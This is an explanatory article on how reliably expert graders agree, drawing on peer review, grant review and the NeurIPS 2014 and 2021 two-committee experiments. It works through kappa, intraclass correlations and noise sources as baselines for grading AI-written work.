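# What peer review, essay scoring and clinical chart review show about the reliability of expert grading of AI work

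## How agreement between expert graders is measured

Expert grading means asking a qualified person to judge work that has no answer key, such as a research paper, a grant application, an exam essay or the treatment of a patient. It is reliable to the extent that repeated or independent gradings of the same work give the same result. Journals, research funders, examination boards and hospitals have studied this reliability for decades. Reliability now matters for AI work too, because researchers ask experts to grade the reports, plans and medical advice that AI systems produce, sometimes in blinded comparisons with human work.

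In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, Kara and Işık (2026) had three neurosurgeons grade 90 chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after an operation to fuse vertebrae in the lower back. They built no answer key, since no single guideline covers the subject and surgeons differ in their practice. Each surgeon scored every answer from 1 to 4 without knowing which model had produced it. On one answer, about wound discharge, one surgeon gave a 2 for accuracy, the score for an important error or omission. The other two gave it a 3 or a 4. Nobody adjudicated, and Kara and Işık averaged the scores. Someone who consulted only one of the surgeons could have concluded that the answer was sound or that it was deficient, depending on the surgeon.

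Older fields of expert judgment offer baselines for grading AI work because their graders also judge long, open-ended work without an answer key, and have done so on a far larger scale. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) drew on 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. Agreement rates in studies like these indicate how much agreement to expect from competent people, so a low rate in AI grading does not by itself show that the graders were careless. The comparison is imperfect because AI answers to one prompt may resemble each other more closely than grant applications do, and that alone can change the measured reliability.

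### Reliability and validity

Validity is the degree to which a grade reflects the quality the grader set out to measure. Suppose two experts grade ten literature reviews written by an AI system, and both mostly reward smooth prose without realizing it. Their scores match on all ten, but four of the reviews cite papers that do not exist, and neither expert checked the references. Their grades are perfectly reliable but largely invalid. A third expert with the same habits would make the grades seem more trustworthy without making them more valid.

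Reliability nevertheless limits how valid a set of ratings can be, as ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*. In classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus random error, the correlation between a score and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If scores have a reliability of 0.25, their correlation with actual quality can therefore be at most 0.5, even if the graders are experts.

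Some disagreement between experts is useful, because two reviewers with different training may catch different faults. Hesselberg and colleagues accept this but argue that it has limits. They compare a grading process to a thermometer, which is still usable if two readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C but unreliable if they differ by 3 °C, whatever the reason.

### Percent agreement and kappa

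The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Chance alone can make it high, depending on the base rate, which is how often each verdict occurs. Two graders who each accept 25% of reports at random, without reading them, both accept a given report with probability 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 and both reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so they agree 62.5% of the time. If each accepts only 5% at random, they agree 90.5% of the time.

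Kappa corrects for this. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* derives it by removing the chance agreements from both the number of agreements and the number of cases, which leaves

κ = (Pa − Pc) / (1 − Pc),

where Pa is the observed agreement and Pc the agreement due to chance. A value of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative values are possible. Suppose two graders, A and B, each read the same 100 AI-written reports:

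| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| A rejects | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The two graders both accept 15 of the 100 reports and both reject 65, so observed agreement (Pa) is 0.80. Each accepts a quarter of the reports, so chance agreement (Pc) is 0.625, as in the random case. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.175 / 0.375, or about 0.47. If each grader had accepted half the reports and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60.

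Bornmann and colleagues found a mean kappa of 0.17 for journal peer review. If two reviewers each accepted a quarter of submissions, a kappa of 0.17 would mean they agreed on about 69% of papers, compared with 62.5% by chance at the same acceptance rate. An editor who saw only the 69% might think the reviews were more reliable than they are.

Kappa can be close to zero despite high agreement when raters put nearly every case in the same category. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one checklist item they reached 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, of only 0.027. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and the ratings were so uneven that chance agreement was also about 97%. On five other items all eight raters gave identical ratings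 throughout, and the researchers could not compute kappa.

Analysts can't observe chance agreement directly, so they have to estimate it. For Cohen's kappa, the usual version of the statistic, they calculate it from how often each grader uses each category, as if graders chose verdicts at random at those rates. But experts who reject an obviously bad report are not choosing at random. Statisticians have proposed other estimates, including Gwet's, and still disagree about which is best. Readers need to see kappa, percent agreement and the base rate together, because when a verdict is rare, a low kappa is weak evidence of bad grading and high percent agreement is weak evidence of good grading.

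### The intraclass correlation

Most expert grading produces scores on a scale, and there an exact match is too strict a test. Graders who give 6 and 7 out of 10 disagree less than graders who give 2 and 9. Weighted versions of kappa allow for this by counting large disagreements more heavily. The more common tool for scores is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the items:

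ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance).

*A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates the ratio behind the intraclass correlation coefficient with six invented patients whose spinal movement a clinician measures in degrees. Two measurements are correct, two are 4 degrees too high and two are 4 degrees too low. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8. Reliability is the true variance divided by the total, 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43, so more than half of the variation in the readings is measurement error.

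Koo and Li call intraclass correlations below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. These bands are a rule of thumb, and Koo and Li recommend applying them to the confidence interval around an estimate. That interval is often wide in small studies.

When every grader scores every item, error variance comes partly from differences in the graders' general severity and partly from how particular graders respond to particular items, mixed with random error. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of *agreement* counts both parts as error, while an ICC of *consistency* leaves out severity. If one grader always scores two points below another, the ICC of consistency can still be perfect, but the ICC of agreement will be lower. Consistency is enough for ranking several AI systems when the same graders score all of them. Agreement matters when a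 report must reach a pass mark, because the severe grader will fail work that the lenient one passes.

According to ten Hove and colleagues, agreement on a single dataset can be rated anywhere from poor to almost perfect depending on which coefficient the researcher chooses, which makes it possible to pick one that gives a flattering result. A report of "good agreement" therefore means little unless it names the coefficient.

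### One grader or several

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can describe the reliability of one grader's score or of the mean score of several graders. Kara and Işık report both. For accuracy, the ICC was 0.25 for a single neurosurgeon (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.39) and 0.50 for the mean of all three. For relevance, the figures were 0.15 and 0.35, and for a composite of four quality scores, they were 0.52 and 0.77. The single-grader figure is the one that matters to anyone who plans to rely on one expert's verdict, even when a study's abstract gives the higher figure.

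Averaging helps because the graders' separate errors partly cancel, while real differences between items stay. With k independent graders, the error variance of the mean is the error variance of one grader divided by k. Putting that into the ICC gives the Spearman–Brown formula,

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where r is the reliability of one grader and r_k the reliability of the mean of k graders. For r = 0.25 and three graders, r_k is 0.75 / 1.5 = 0.50, which is the value that Kara and Işık observed. For nine graders it is 2.25 / 3 = 0.75, the threshold of "good".

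| Graders averaged (one grader: r = 0.25) | Reliability of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 0.90 |

The returns diminish quickly. Two additional graders double the reliability of the first, and going from 0.75 to 0.90 takes eighteen more.

Real data follow the formula fairly well. *Better Together* reports the reliability of mean scores for groups of two to fifteen raters who graded intelligence reports. Reliability was 0.498 for two raters, from which the formula predicts 0.60 for three raters and 0.88 for fifteen. The observed values were 0.608 and 0.897. At the four Norwegian funders, the ICC of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29, and Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that it would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application for the mean score to reach 0.75. The funders used three to five on average.

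The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent. That assumption fails when graders confer before scoring or have learned the same mistaken rule. Their mean score can then look highly reliable even though averaging has not reduced the error they share.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The way to improve a grading process depends on where its errors come from. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide unwanted variation in judgment into three kinds. Level noise comes from a grader's general severity, pattern noise from a grader's reaction to a particular item, and occasion noise from the moment of grading.

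Suppose grader A gives three reports 8, 6 and 4 out of 10, and grader B gives them 6, 4 and 2. B is two points harsher on every report, and this difference is entirely level noise. Grader C gives the same reports 4, 6 and 8. C's average equals A's, but C ranks the reports in the opposite order because C weighs sourcing where A weighs argument. This difference in ranking is pattern noise. If A rereads the first report a week later, after a run of weak ones, and gives it a 9, the extra point is occasion noise.

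Level noise is the easiest kind to remove. Subtracting each grader's own average from their scores makes A and B identical, if both graded work of similar overall quality. Randomly assigning reports helps ensure this. Having graders practice on the same sample reports can also make them similarly severe before grading begins. Pairwise comparison, in which the grader only picks the better of two reports, avoids the problem because a harsh grader is harsh on both.

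None of these adjustments for severity reconciles A with C. Written criteria reduce pattern noise by setting in advance how much sourcing and argument count, and adding graders reduces it by averaging out individual preferences. Having the same grader reread the reports on another day, in a different order, reduces occasion noise but leaves that grader's severity and preferences in place. A new grader usually adds more, because averaging over different graders reduces all three kinds of noise.

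An analyst can separate these kinds of noise only if the grading is planned for it. If every grader scores every item once, the analyst can isolate severity but can't tell pattern noise from occasion noise. That requires the same grader to score the same item at least twice. If each item goes to its own set of graders, the analyst can't separate even severity from the rest of the error.

Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement in grant review as the average distance between a reviewer's score and the mean score for the same application. At the funders they studied, adjusting all scores for each reviewer's leniency or strictness reduced this distance by only about 1.5%. They expect larger gains from clearer criteria, structured review forms and additional independent reviews, though these would also be incremental.

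### Range restriction

The ICC can also be low because the items are similar in quality, even when the graders are not at fault. This effect, known as range restriction, occurs because the ICC is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences in quality. Suppose graders score a mixed pool of reports, and quality and grader error each have a variance of 3. The single-grader ICC is 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.50. If the organisers then keep only the better reports, the variance in quality might fall to 1. With the same graders and the same error, the ICC is now 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, and the number of graders needed for a reliability of 0.75 rises from three to nine.

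Reviewers for the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, differed from the mean score by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest disagreement of the four funders, yet the foundation had the lowest single-review ICC, 0.18. Its scores also had the narrowest spread. Something similar probably happened with the neurosurgeons, who gave the top mark in 76.7% of their accuracy ratings, leaving little variance attributable to differences between the answers. As AI systems improve and more of their answers score near the top of a scale, measured reliability may fall even if graders judge as well as before.

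Range restriction explains more of a low reliability figure in some cases than in others. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies in which ICCs for several reviewers ran from 0.00 to 0.50. Several of these studies had covered only a restricted range, such as the top 18% of applications, and a new analysis of full ranges found higher values. The effect looks smaller in workplaces. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* attributes 13% of the reduction in reliability to range restriction for multi-item ratings of overall job performance that supervisors gave for research. The share was about 2% for single-item research ratings and undetectable for ratings given for administrative purposes. Researchers who blame range restriction for a low ICC should therefore show the spread of their scores.

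Hesselberg and colleagues argue that a review process is unreliable if assigning different reviewers would probably reverse the decision, whether the cause is noise, honest differences of opinion or a pool of nearly equal candidates. The remedy depends on the cause, however. Training graders will not help them separate reports that are equally good. More graders can detect small differences where they exist, and a harder task can separate systems that score about the same on an easy one.

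## The NeurIPS 2014 experiment with two committees

The most direct way to find out whether different reviewers would have reversed a decision is to run the whole process twice on the same work. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence did this in 2014 as program chairs of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS, then abbreviated NIPS). It is one of the main machine learning conferences, and employers and universities consider papers accepted there when deciding whom to hire or give tenure.

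### Design

The conference received 1,678 submissions in 2014. In *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, Lawrence explains that he and Cortes chose 170 of them at random and split the program committee in two. They assigned reviewers to the halves at random, but placed some senior members by hand so that both halves had experts in every area. Each half put all 170 papers through the full review process. Reviewers scored the papers, authors replied in writing, the reviewers discussed the replies, and senior members called area chairs settled the decisions with the program chairs. Four papers dropped out, which left 166 with two independent decisions.

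Reviewers gave each paper a quality score from 1 to 10, where 6 meant just above the threshold for acceptance and 5 just below it. Most had four papers to review. Reviewers did not know which papers the other committee was also reviewing, but the area chairs did, and Lawrence cannot rule out that area chairs treated these papers slightly more favorably. The two committees accepted 25.3% and 25.8% of the duplicated papers, compared with 23.1% for the rest of the conference, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

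The experiment repeated the entire process that leads to a decision, including the discussion, whereas most studies of peer review compare individual reviewers. It therefore measures how far the outcome depends on which committee a paper is assigned to. Before reviewing began, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%.

### Results

| | Committee 2 accepts | Committee 2 rejects | Total |
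|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 1 accepts | 22 | 21 | 43 |
| Committee 1 rejects | 22 | 101 | 123 |
| Total | 44 | 122 | 166 |

The committees disagreed on 43 (21 + 22) of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. Cortes and Lawrence's later analysis, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), gives the rate as 25.0% in the main text and 0.259 in an appendix. The counts match the appendix figure.

The committees agreed on 74% of papers. Chance agreement at these acceptance rates is 61%, so kappa is 0.33, about twice the mean of 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers. Committee decisions should be somewhat more consistent than individual reviews, since each decision draws on several reviews.

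Accept precision is the share of one committee's accepted papers that a second, independent committee would also accept. It was 51% (22 of 43) for committee 1 and 50% (22 of 44) for committee 2. Rejections were more stable, with each committee rejecting about 82% or 83% of the papers that the other had rejected.

If two committees had each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have agreed on only about 10 acceptances, for an accept precision of 25%. The real committees' accept precision was twice that, but still far below the 100% that complete agreement would give.

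The estimate of 50% is imprecise because it depends on only 65 papers that at least one committee accepted. To find the range of plausible values, Lawrence sorted papers by three outcomes: accepted by both committees, accepted by one, or rejected by both. He began by treating every combination of probabilities for these outcomes as equally likely, then updated them with the counts of 22, 43 and 101. For each plausible combination he calculated

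accept precision = 2p₂ / (2p₂ + p₁),

where p₂ is the probability that both committees accept a paper and p₁ the probability that exactly one does. The factor of 2 is there because a paper accepted by both appears on both lists. The result was 0.51 ± 0.13, or 38% to 64%. Cortes and Lawrence give the upper limit as 64% in one place and 62% in another. Random selection, at 25%, falls well outside the interval. The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021 and got nearly the same result, with 50.6% of accepted papers rejected by the other committee compared with 49.5% in 2014, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

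### Early estimates and simple models

Early estimates were higher. Eric Price, a computer scientist who attended the conference, wrote in a guest blog post in December 2014 that a second review would reject about 57% of accepted papers, with an interval of 40% to 75%. He knew that the committees had disagreed on 43 papers but not how many each had accepted, so he assumed that each had accepted 22.5% of the 166 papers, or 37 to 38. They had actually accepted 43 and 44, and dividing the 43 disagreements by the combined total of 87 gives about 50%. John Langford, writing in Communications of the ACM, used the term "arbitrariness" for the probability that a second review would reject an accepted paper, and put it at about 60%. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) used that early figure to estimate the probability at 61%, with an interval of 43% to 73%.

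Price also proposed a crude model of how such results could arise, in which every committee rejects the same half of the submissions and flips a coin for each of the rest. For 166 papers, this predicts about 21 accepted by both committees, 42 by only one and 104 by neither. The final counts were close to this, at 22, 43 and 101.

François formalized the same idea in a model where a share x of submissions meets basic standards of quality and each of those has a probability y of acceptance. The overall acceptance rate is xy, and the arbitrariness, meaning the probability that a second committee rejects an accepted paper, is 1 − y. With an acceptance rate of 22.5% and an arbitrariness of 60%, y is 0.40 and x is 0.225 / 0.40, or 56%. François concluded that the conference could reduce arbitrariness by accepting more of the papers that met the basic standards. However, his interval for x ran from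 34% to 83%, which is too wide to use for setting an acceptance rate.

Price pointed out that nearly the opposite model also fits the results, one in which a few outstanding papers always get in and every other paper has the same small chance. The outstanding papers would make up 7% of submissions on his early figures and about 10% on the final counts. François tested mixtures of the two models and found that adding a 5% share of papers certain to be accepted improved the fit by an amount he described as barely worth mentioning. The decisions alone therefore don't show whether committees agree mainly on the worst papers or mainly on the best.

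### How much of a score reflects the paper

Reviewers' scores contain more information than accept and reject decisions. The conference already had a statistical model of them, because its organizers had long adjusted for harsh and lenient reviewers. John Platt introduced the first version in 2002. *Reviewer Calibration for NIPS* (2014), a post on Lawrence's blog, sets out the version used in 2014. It divides the score that reviewer j gives paper i into three parts:

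y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij.

The first part, f_i, is the quality of the paper, which is the same for every reviewer. The second, b_j, is the reviewer's offset, which is how much higher or lower they score papers in general than other reviewers do. The third, ε_ij, is the reviewer's subjective opinion of the paper, which may differ from others' because of expertise or perspective. In the terms used earlier, the offset is level noise, and subjective opinion combines pattern noise and occasion noise.

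An analyst cannot see these parts directly but can estimate how much each one varies. Two reviews of the same paper share f_i, so the more closely such pairs match, the larger the estimated variance in paper quality. Two reviews by the same person share b_j, so a reviewer whose scores are all high or all low adds to the estimated variance of the offsets. The remaining variation counts as subjective opinion. The model assumes that each part follows a bell curve, which leaves only an overall mean and three variances to estimate from about 6,000 scores.

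The estimated variances were 1.28 for paper quality (46% of the total), 0.24 for reviewer offset (9%) and 1.27 for subjective opinion (45%). The standard deviation was 1.13 points for both quality and opinion, and 0.49 for the offset. A paper with a quality of 6.5 could receive 6.5 − 0.5 − 1.1 = 4.9, just below the acceptance threshold, from a somewhat harsh reviewer who liked it less than most people would. A somewhat lenient reviewer who liked it more could give it 8.1, a clear accept, and neither reviewer would be unusual.

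With the offset removed, quality makes up 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.502, of the remaining variance, which is why Cortes and Lawrence say that half of the variation in scores was subjective. "Quality" here means anything that leads reviewers of the same paper to give similar scores, including a shared preference for fashionable topics.

Cortes and Lawrence then simulated a conference to see how half-subjective scores would affect decisions. They gave each simulated paper a single quality value, and each reviewer on the two committees added a random personal opinion to it. Opinions had the same variance as quality. Each committee averaged its reviewers' scores and accepted the top papers. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation predicted an accept precision of 61% to 63%.

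### Testing the model against the two committees

The simulation predicts more agreement than the experiment found, but the experiment's interval extends to about 62% or 64%, so the decisions alone do not rule the model out. The scores provide a sharper test. Cortes and Lawrence compare the share of 0.502 with the correlation between the two committees' average scores for the same papers, which was 0.55 ± 0.065. These measure different things, because the share describes a single reviewer's score and the correlation describes the average of about three.

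The Spearman–Brown formula makes them comparable. The calculations that follow are not in Cortes and Lawrence's paper. If one review has a reliability of 0.502 and reviewers' opinions are independent, the mean of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.502 / (1 + 2 × 0.502), or 0.75. The averages of two such committees should then correlate at 0.75. Leaving the reviewers' offsets in the scores lowers the prediction only to 0.72. With 166 papers, a 95% interval around the observed correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.43 to 0.65, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap.

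Working backward from the observed correlation gives a lower reliability. For the averages of three independent reviews to correlate at 0.55, each review must have a reliability of 0.55 / (3 − 2 × 0.55), or 0.29. If both committees' average scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the top quarter, the same correlation gives an accept precision of 51%, the share of papers above one committee's cutoff that are also above the other's.

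| | Reliability of one review | Correlation between three-review means | Accept precision at 25% acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the model's variances | 0.50 | 0.75 | 64% |
| Implied by the observed correlation | 0.29 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Observed | – | 0.55 | about 50% |

A reliability of 0.29 fits both the scores and the decisions, so it is a better baseline for a single conference review than 0.50. It is also at the top of the 0.18 to 0.29 range that Hesselberg and colleagues found for single grant reviews.

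The model overstated reliability, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influenced each other. Lawrence published the code for the analysis with a 2024 talk, *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*. The code loads a file of reviews dated September 6, 2014, after authors had replied and the papers had been discussed, and three days before the decisions went out. By then, reviewers could have moved their scores toward their colleagues' scores. The file also lists the two copies of each duplicated paper under separate numbers, so the model treats them as different papers. If three reviewers on one committee had agreed on a 7 after discussion and the three on the other had agreed on a 5, the model would have treated the scores as agreement about two papers of different quality.

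For the predicted correlation to fall from 0.75 to 0.55, about a quarter of the variance labeled as paper quality would have to be specific to one committee. Discussion may not be the only source of this variance, since reviewers on one committee might have thought alike from the start, for example if an area chair tended to choose people with a similar outlook. Comparing the committees' scores from before and after discussion would help to separate these explanations.

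Expert panels that discuss an AI system's research plans before scoring them face the same problem. Having a second panel grade even a random tenth of the plans, as the conference did with its papers, would show how much the scores depend on the panel.

Adjusting for severity barely changed the correlation between the committees, which was 0.544 with raw scores and 0.546 with adjusted ones. Offsets accounted for only 9% of the variance in scores, and averaging had already reduced them, so the adjustment had little left to remove. Hesselberg and colleagues saw a similarly small gain from adjustment in grant review.

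### Scores and later citations

To check the validity of reviewers' scores as well as their reliability, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores in 2021 with citation counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic literature. They used the logarithm of the counts so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the result. They analyzed accepted and rejected papers separately because appearing at the conference may itself bring a paper more citations.

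The correlation between quality scores and citations was 0.051 ± 0.049 among accepted papers and 0.22 ± 0.038 among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers." This result favors Price's first model, in which committees can recognize the weakest submissions but choose among the rest more or less by chance. Lawrence repeated the comparison with citation counts from May 2024 and again found very little correlation among accepted papers.

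The difference between the correlations for rejected papers (0.22) and accepted papers (0.05) is probably smaller than it looks. For samples of this size, the margins correspond to about one standard error, so the true correlation among accepted papers could plausibly be as high as 0.15. Range restriction also matters. If committees accepted strictly by score, accepted papers would all come from the top quarter, where scores spread only about two-thirds as widely as among the rest. A relationship that produces a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would then produce only about 0.15 among accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is only about two standard errors below that, and the 0.22 is uncertain too.

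The figure for rejected papers is also less reliable because Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of the 1,264 papers that did not appear at the conference. If the missing papers were mostly weak ones that nobody cited, the true correlation would be higher. Of the papers they traced, 427 had come out in other venues, including 72 at AAAI and 33 at ICML (two other leading AI conferences) and 15 at a later NeurIPS. Another 177 existed only as preprints, and 76 were online with no sign of where they had been published. Rejection in 2014 often only delayed publication, as one would expect if a second committee would have accepted about one in six of the rejected papers.

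Two of the reviewers' other ratings predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their quality scores did. Reviewers judged, yes or no, whether a paper might have a major impact on part of the field, and this correlated with citations at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews, rated from 1 to 5, correlated at 0.25. This seems odd, since a reviewer can be confident that a paper is bad. Lawrence suggests that an elegant idea or clear writing makes some papers easier to understand, which both raises reviewers' confidence and attracts citations. If so, organizers who favored papers with confident reviewers would not improve their selection much, except by rewarding clarity.

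Citations are also an imperfect standard. They depend on how many people work on a topic, and other researchers may cite a flawed paper because it is useful or because they want to correct it. The conference asked reviewers to consider technical quality, clarity, originality and significance, and acknowledged in its instructions that a technically strong paper might generate little follow-up research. A careful reviewer could therefore give a high score to a sound paper that few people would cite. Lawrence thinks the conference is good at judging technical skill but not impact. The near-zero correlation supports only the claim about impact, because citation counts can't be used to check whether reviewers judged technical skill correctly.

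### Consistency and correctness

These results don't imply that a conference should maximize agreement, because, as Cortes and Lawrence stress, consistent decisions are not necessarily correct. They give the example of a rule based on the number of references in a paper. Two committees applying it would always agree, but their decisions would have little to do with the quality of the research. Langford made the same point with a more absurd rule, under which a conference computes a digital fingerprint of each paper's file and accepts every paper whose fingerprint ends in two binary zeros. This would accept about a quarter of submissions and give the same result every time.

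Real committees can also become more consistent for bad reasons. Price suggests that hiding authors' names from reviewers probably reduces agreement, because reviewers who can see the names may all favor established researchers. If he is right, revealing the names would raise accept precision but make decisions less fair. Graders of AI reports could likewise agree more if they knew which company had built each system and shared an opinion of that company.

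Lawrence considers a system that is consistently wrong far worse than one that is inconsistently wrong. One reason to agree with him is that when committees make independent mistakes, a good paper can still get in on a later attempt. Conferences rejected one of Price's own papers three times before a leading theory conference accepted it and named it the best student paper. If every committee had shared the same prejudice against it, the fourth would have rejected it too, and measurements of agreement would have made the process look as if it were working well.

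## The NeurIPS 2021 experiment and the effect of selectivity

By 2021 NeurIPS was receiving more than 9,000 submissions a year, over five times as many as in 2014, and researchers often complained that its decisions had become noisier as it grew. That year's program chairs tested this by repeating the two-committee experiment from 2014. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* reported the first results in December 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* gave a fuller analysis in 2023. The larger sample also let the chairs study how agreement changes when a conference accepts fewer papers.

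### Design

The chairs chose 10% of submissions at random and gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then duplicated each paper and randomly split its reviewers and area chairs between the two copies. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had instead divided the whole program committee in two. Making a separate split for each paper made it easier to match reviewers to topics and kept the result from depending on a single division of the committee.

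Unlike the area chairs in 2014, who knew which papers were in the experiment, the 2021 committees did not know that any paper had been duplicated. The copies carried ID numbers left over from withdrawn submissions so that nobody could spot them. Authors whose papers were duplicated learned of the experiment just before they received their reviews. The program chairs asked them to respond to the two sets of reviews independently and to keep the experiment secret. A paper got in if either committee accepted it, unless the other found a fatal flaw.

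### Results

The analysis covers the 882 duplicated papers that were still under review when authors received their reviews. Authors later withdrew 118 of them.

| | Copy 2 accepted | Copy 2 rejected | Withdrawn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 accepted | 99 | 107 | – | 206 |
| Copy 1 rejected | 96 | 462 | – | 558 |
| Withdrawn | – | – | 118 | 118 |
| Total | 195 | 569 | 118 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers (107 + 96), or 23.0%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same average rate, 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. Beygelzimer and colleagues, the program chairs, describe the difference as a 35% improvement over chance, which is a kappa of 0.35. The 2014 committees had a kappa of 0.33.

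The other committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted, so accept precision was 49.4%. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) calculates a 95% interval of 43% to 55%, about half as wide as the one for 2014. The chairs found no evidence that decisions had become noisier. However, the 2014 figure is so imprecise that a change in accept precision of about 14 percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected.

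These figures count the 118 withdrawn papers as agreements, which is reasonable if most authors withdrew because both copies were likely to be rejected. Huang leaves out the withdrawn papers, which raises the disagreement rate to 26.6% (203 of 764) and lowers kappa to about 0.31.

The 2014 data left open whether discussion within each committee had increased disagreement between the committees, and the 2021 scores help answer this. The correlation between the two committees' average scores in 2021 was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews, already close to the 2014 value of 0.55, and rose only to 0.586 after the authors' responses and the discussion. A correlation of 0.575 implies a reliability for one review of about 0.31 with three reviewers per paper or 0.25 with four, similar to the 0.29 estimated for 2014.

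Discussion increased agreement more in a smaller experiment at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), where two committees of 12 members reviewed the same 51 papers. The computer scientist Hannah Bast describes the experiment in *PART 1: From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, a post for Communications of the ACM. She compared how the committees ranked the papers in contention, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after members discussed each paper. ESA is a smaller and more closely knit conference, and Bast kept reminding members to reply to each other, so its discussions may have been better than usual.

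The two committees sometimes reached opposite decisions even when each was unanimous, as happened with 24 of the NeurIPS papers.

### Moving the acceptance line

NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters and selects a few for a spotlight or an oral presentation. In 2021, area chairs also noted whether a decision could reasonably move up or down a level. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these notes to work out how often the committees would have disagreed if the conference had been stricter or more lenient.

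| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Committees disagree | Chance disagreement | Improvement over chance | Accepted papers the other committee rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 8% | 89% |
| All except borderline posters | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 25% | 63% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 35% | 51% |
| Actual decisions plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 35% | 43% |

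The 2023 paper gives the disagreement rate for orals and spotlights as 5.8%, but its counts are 48 of 882, or 5.4%, which is the figure that fits the 8% improvement.

The top row has the lowest disagreement rate because committees select so few papers for orals or spotlights, but it also has the lowest agreement beyond chance. One committee chose 29 papers, the other chose 25, and only 3 were chosen by both. If both had chosen at random, they would have shared about one paper on average, and three or more about one time in 20. With so few shared papers, the true improvement over chance could be anywhere from zero to about 30%.

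Accepting more papers would not have made the committees' judgments more reliable. The other committee would have rejected 43% of accepted papers instead of 51%, but this share would have fallen by the same proportion if the committees had chosen at random. This qualifies François's suggestion that a higher acceptance rate would make decisions less arbitrary. Authors would still benefit, because fewer would lose a place through bad luck.

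### Why the top is harder to separate

A paper that scores very well is usually both good and somewhat lucky with its reviewers, so a second committee will tend to score it lower. If scores follow a bell curve and the two committees' averages correlate at 0.586, a paper's second score will on average be 0.586 times as far from the mean as its first. The table shows what this implies, in standard deviations from the mean score.

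| Group, by first committee's scores | Average first score | Expected second score | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3.1% | 2.26 | 1.32 | 1.87 for the top 3.1% |
| Top 22.7% | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.75 for acceptance |
| Other 77.3% | −0.39 | −0.23 | 0.75 for acceptance |

If reviewed again, the average accepted paper would score almost exactly at the acceptance cutoff, and about half of accepted papers would be accepted again. The average rejected paper would score nearly one standard deviation below the cutoff, so most would be rejected again. The average paper in the top 3.1% would easily be accepted but would miss the higher cutoff, and only about a quarter of this group would make the top 3.1% again, even though reviewers are equally noisy in all three cases.

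This prediction fits the result when papers are chosen by score alone. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates from a chart of the 2021 data that the committees' lists would have overlapped by about 25% if each had picked its top papers by average score. The actual overlap was 11%. Chairs also considered how many people at the conference a paper would interest, and they apparently disagreed about that too. On these figures, roughly half of the fall in agreement at the top comes from the scores and the rest from the chairs' judgment.

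The chairs' choices also poorly predicted whether the other committee would accept a paper at all. That committee rejected 26 of the 48 spotlights (54%), compared with 51% of posters. It accepted all six orals, but only as posters.

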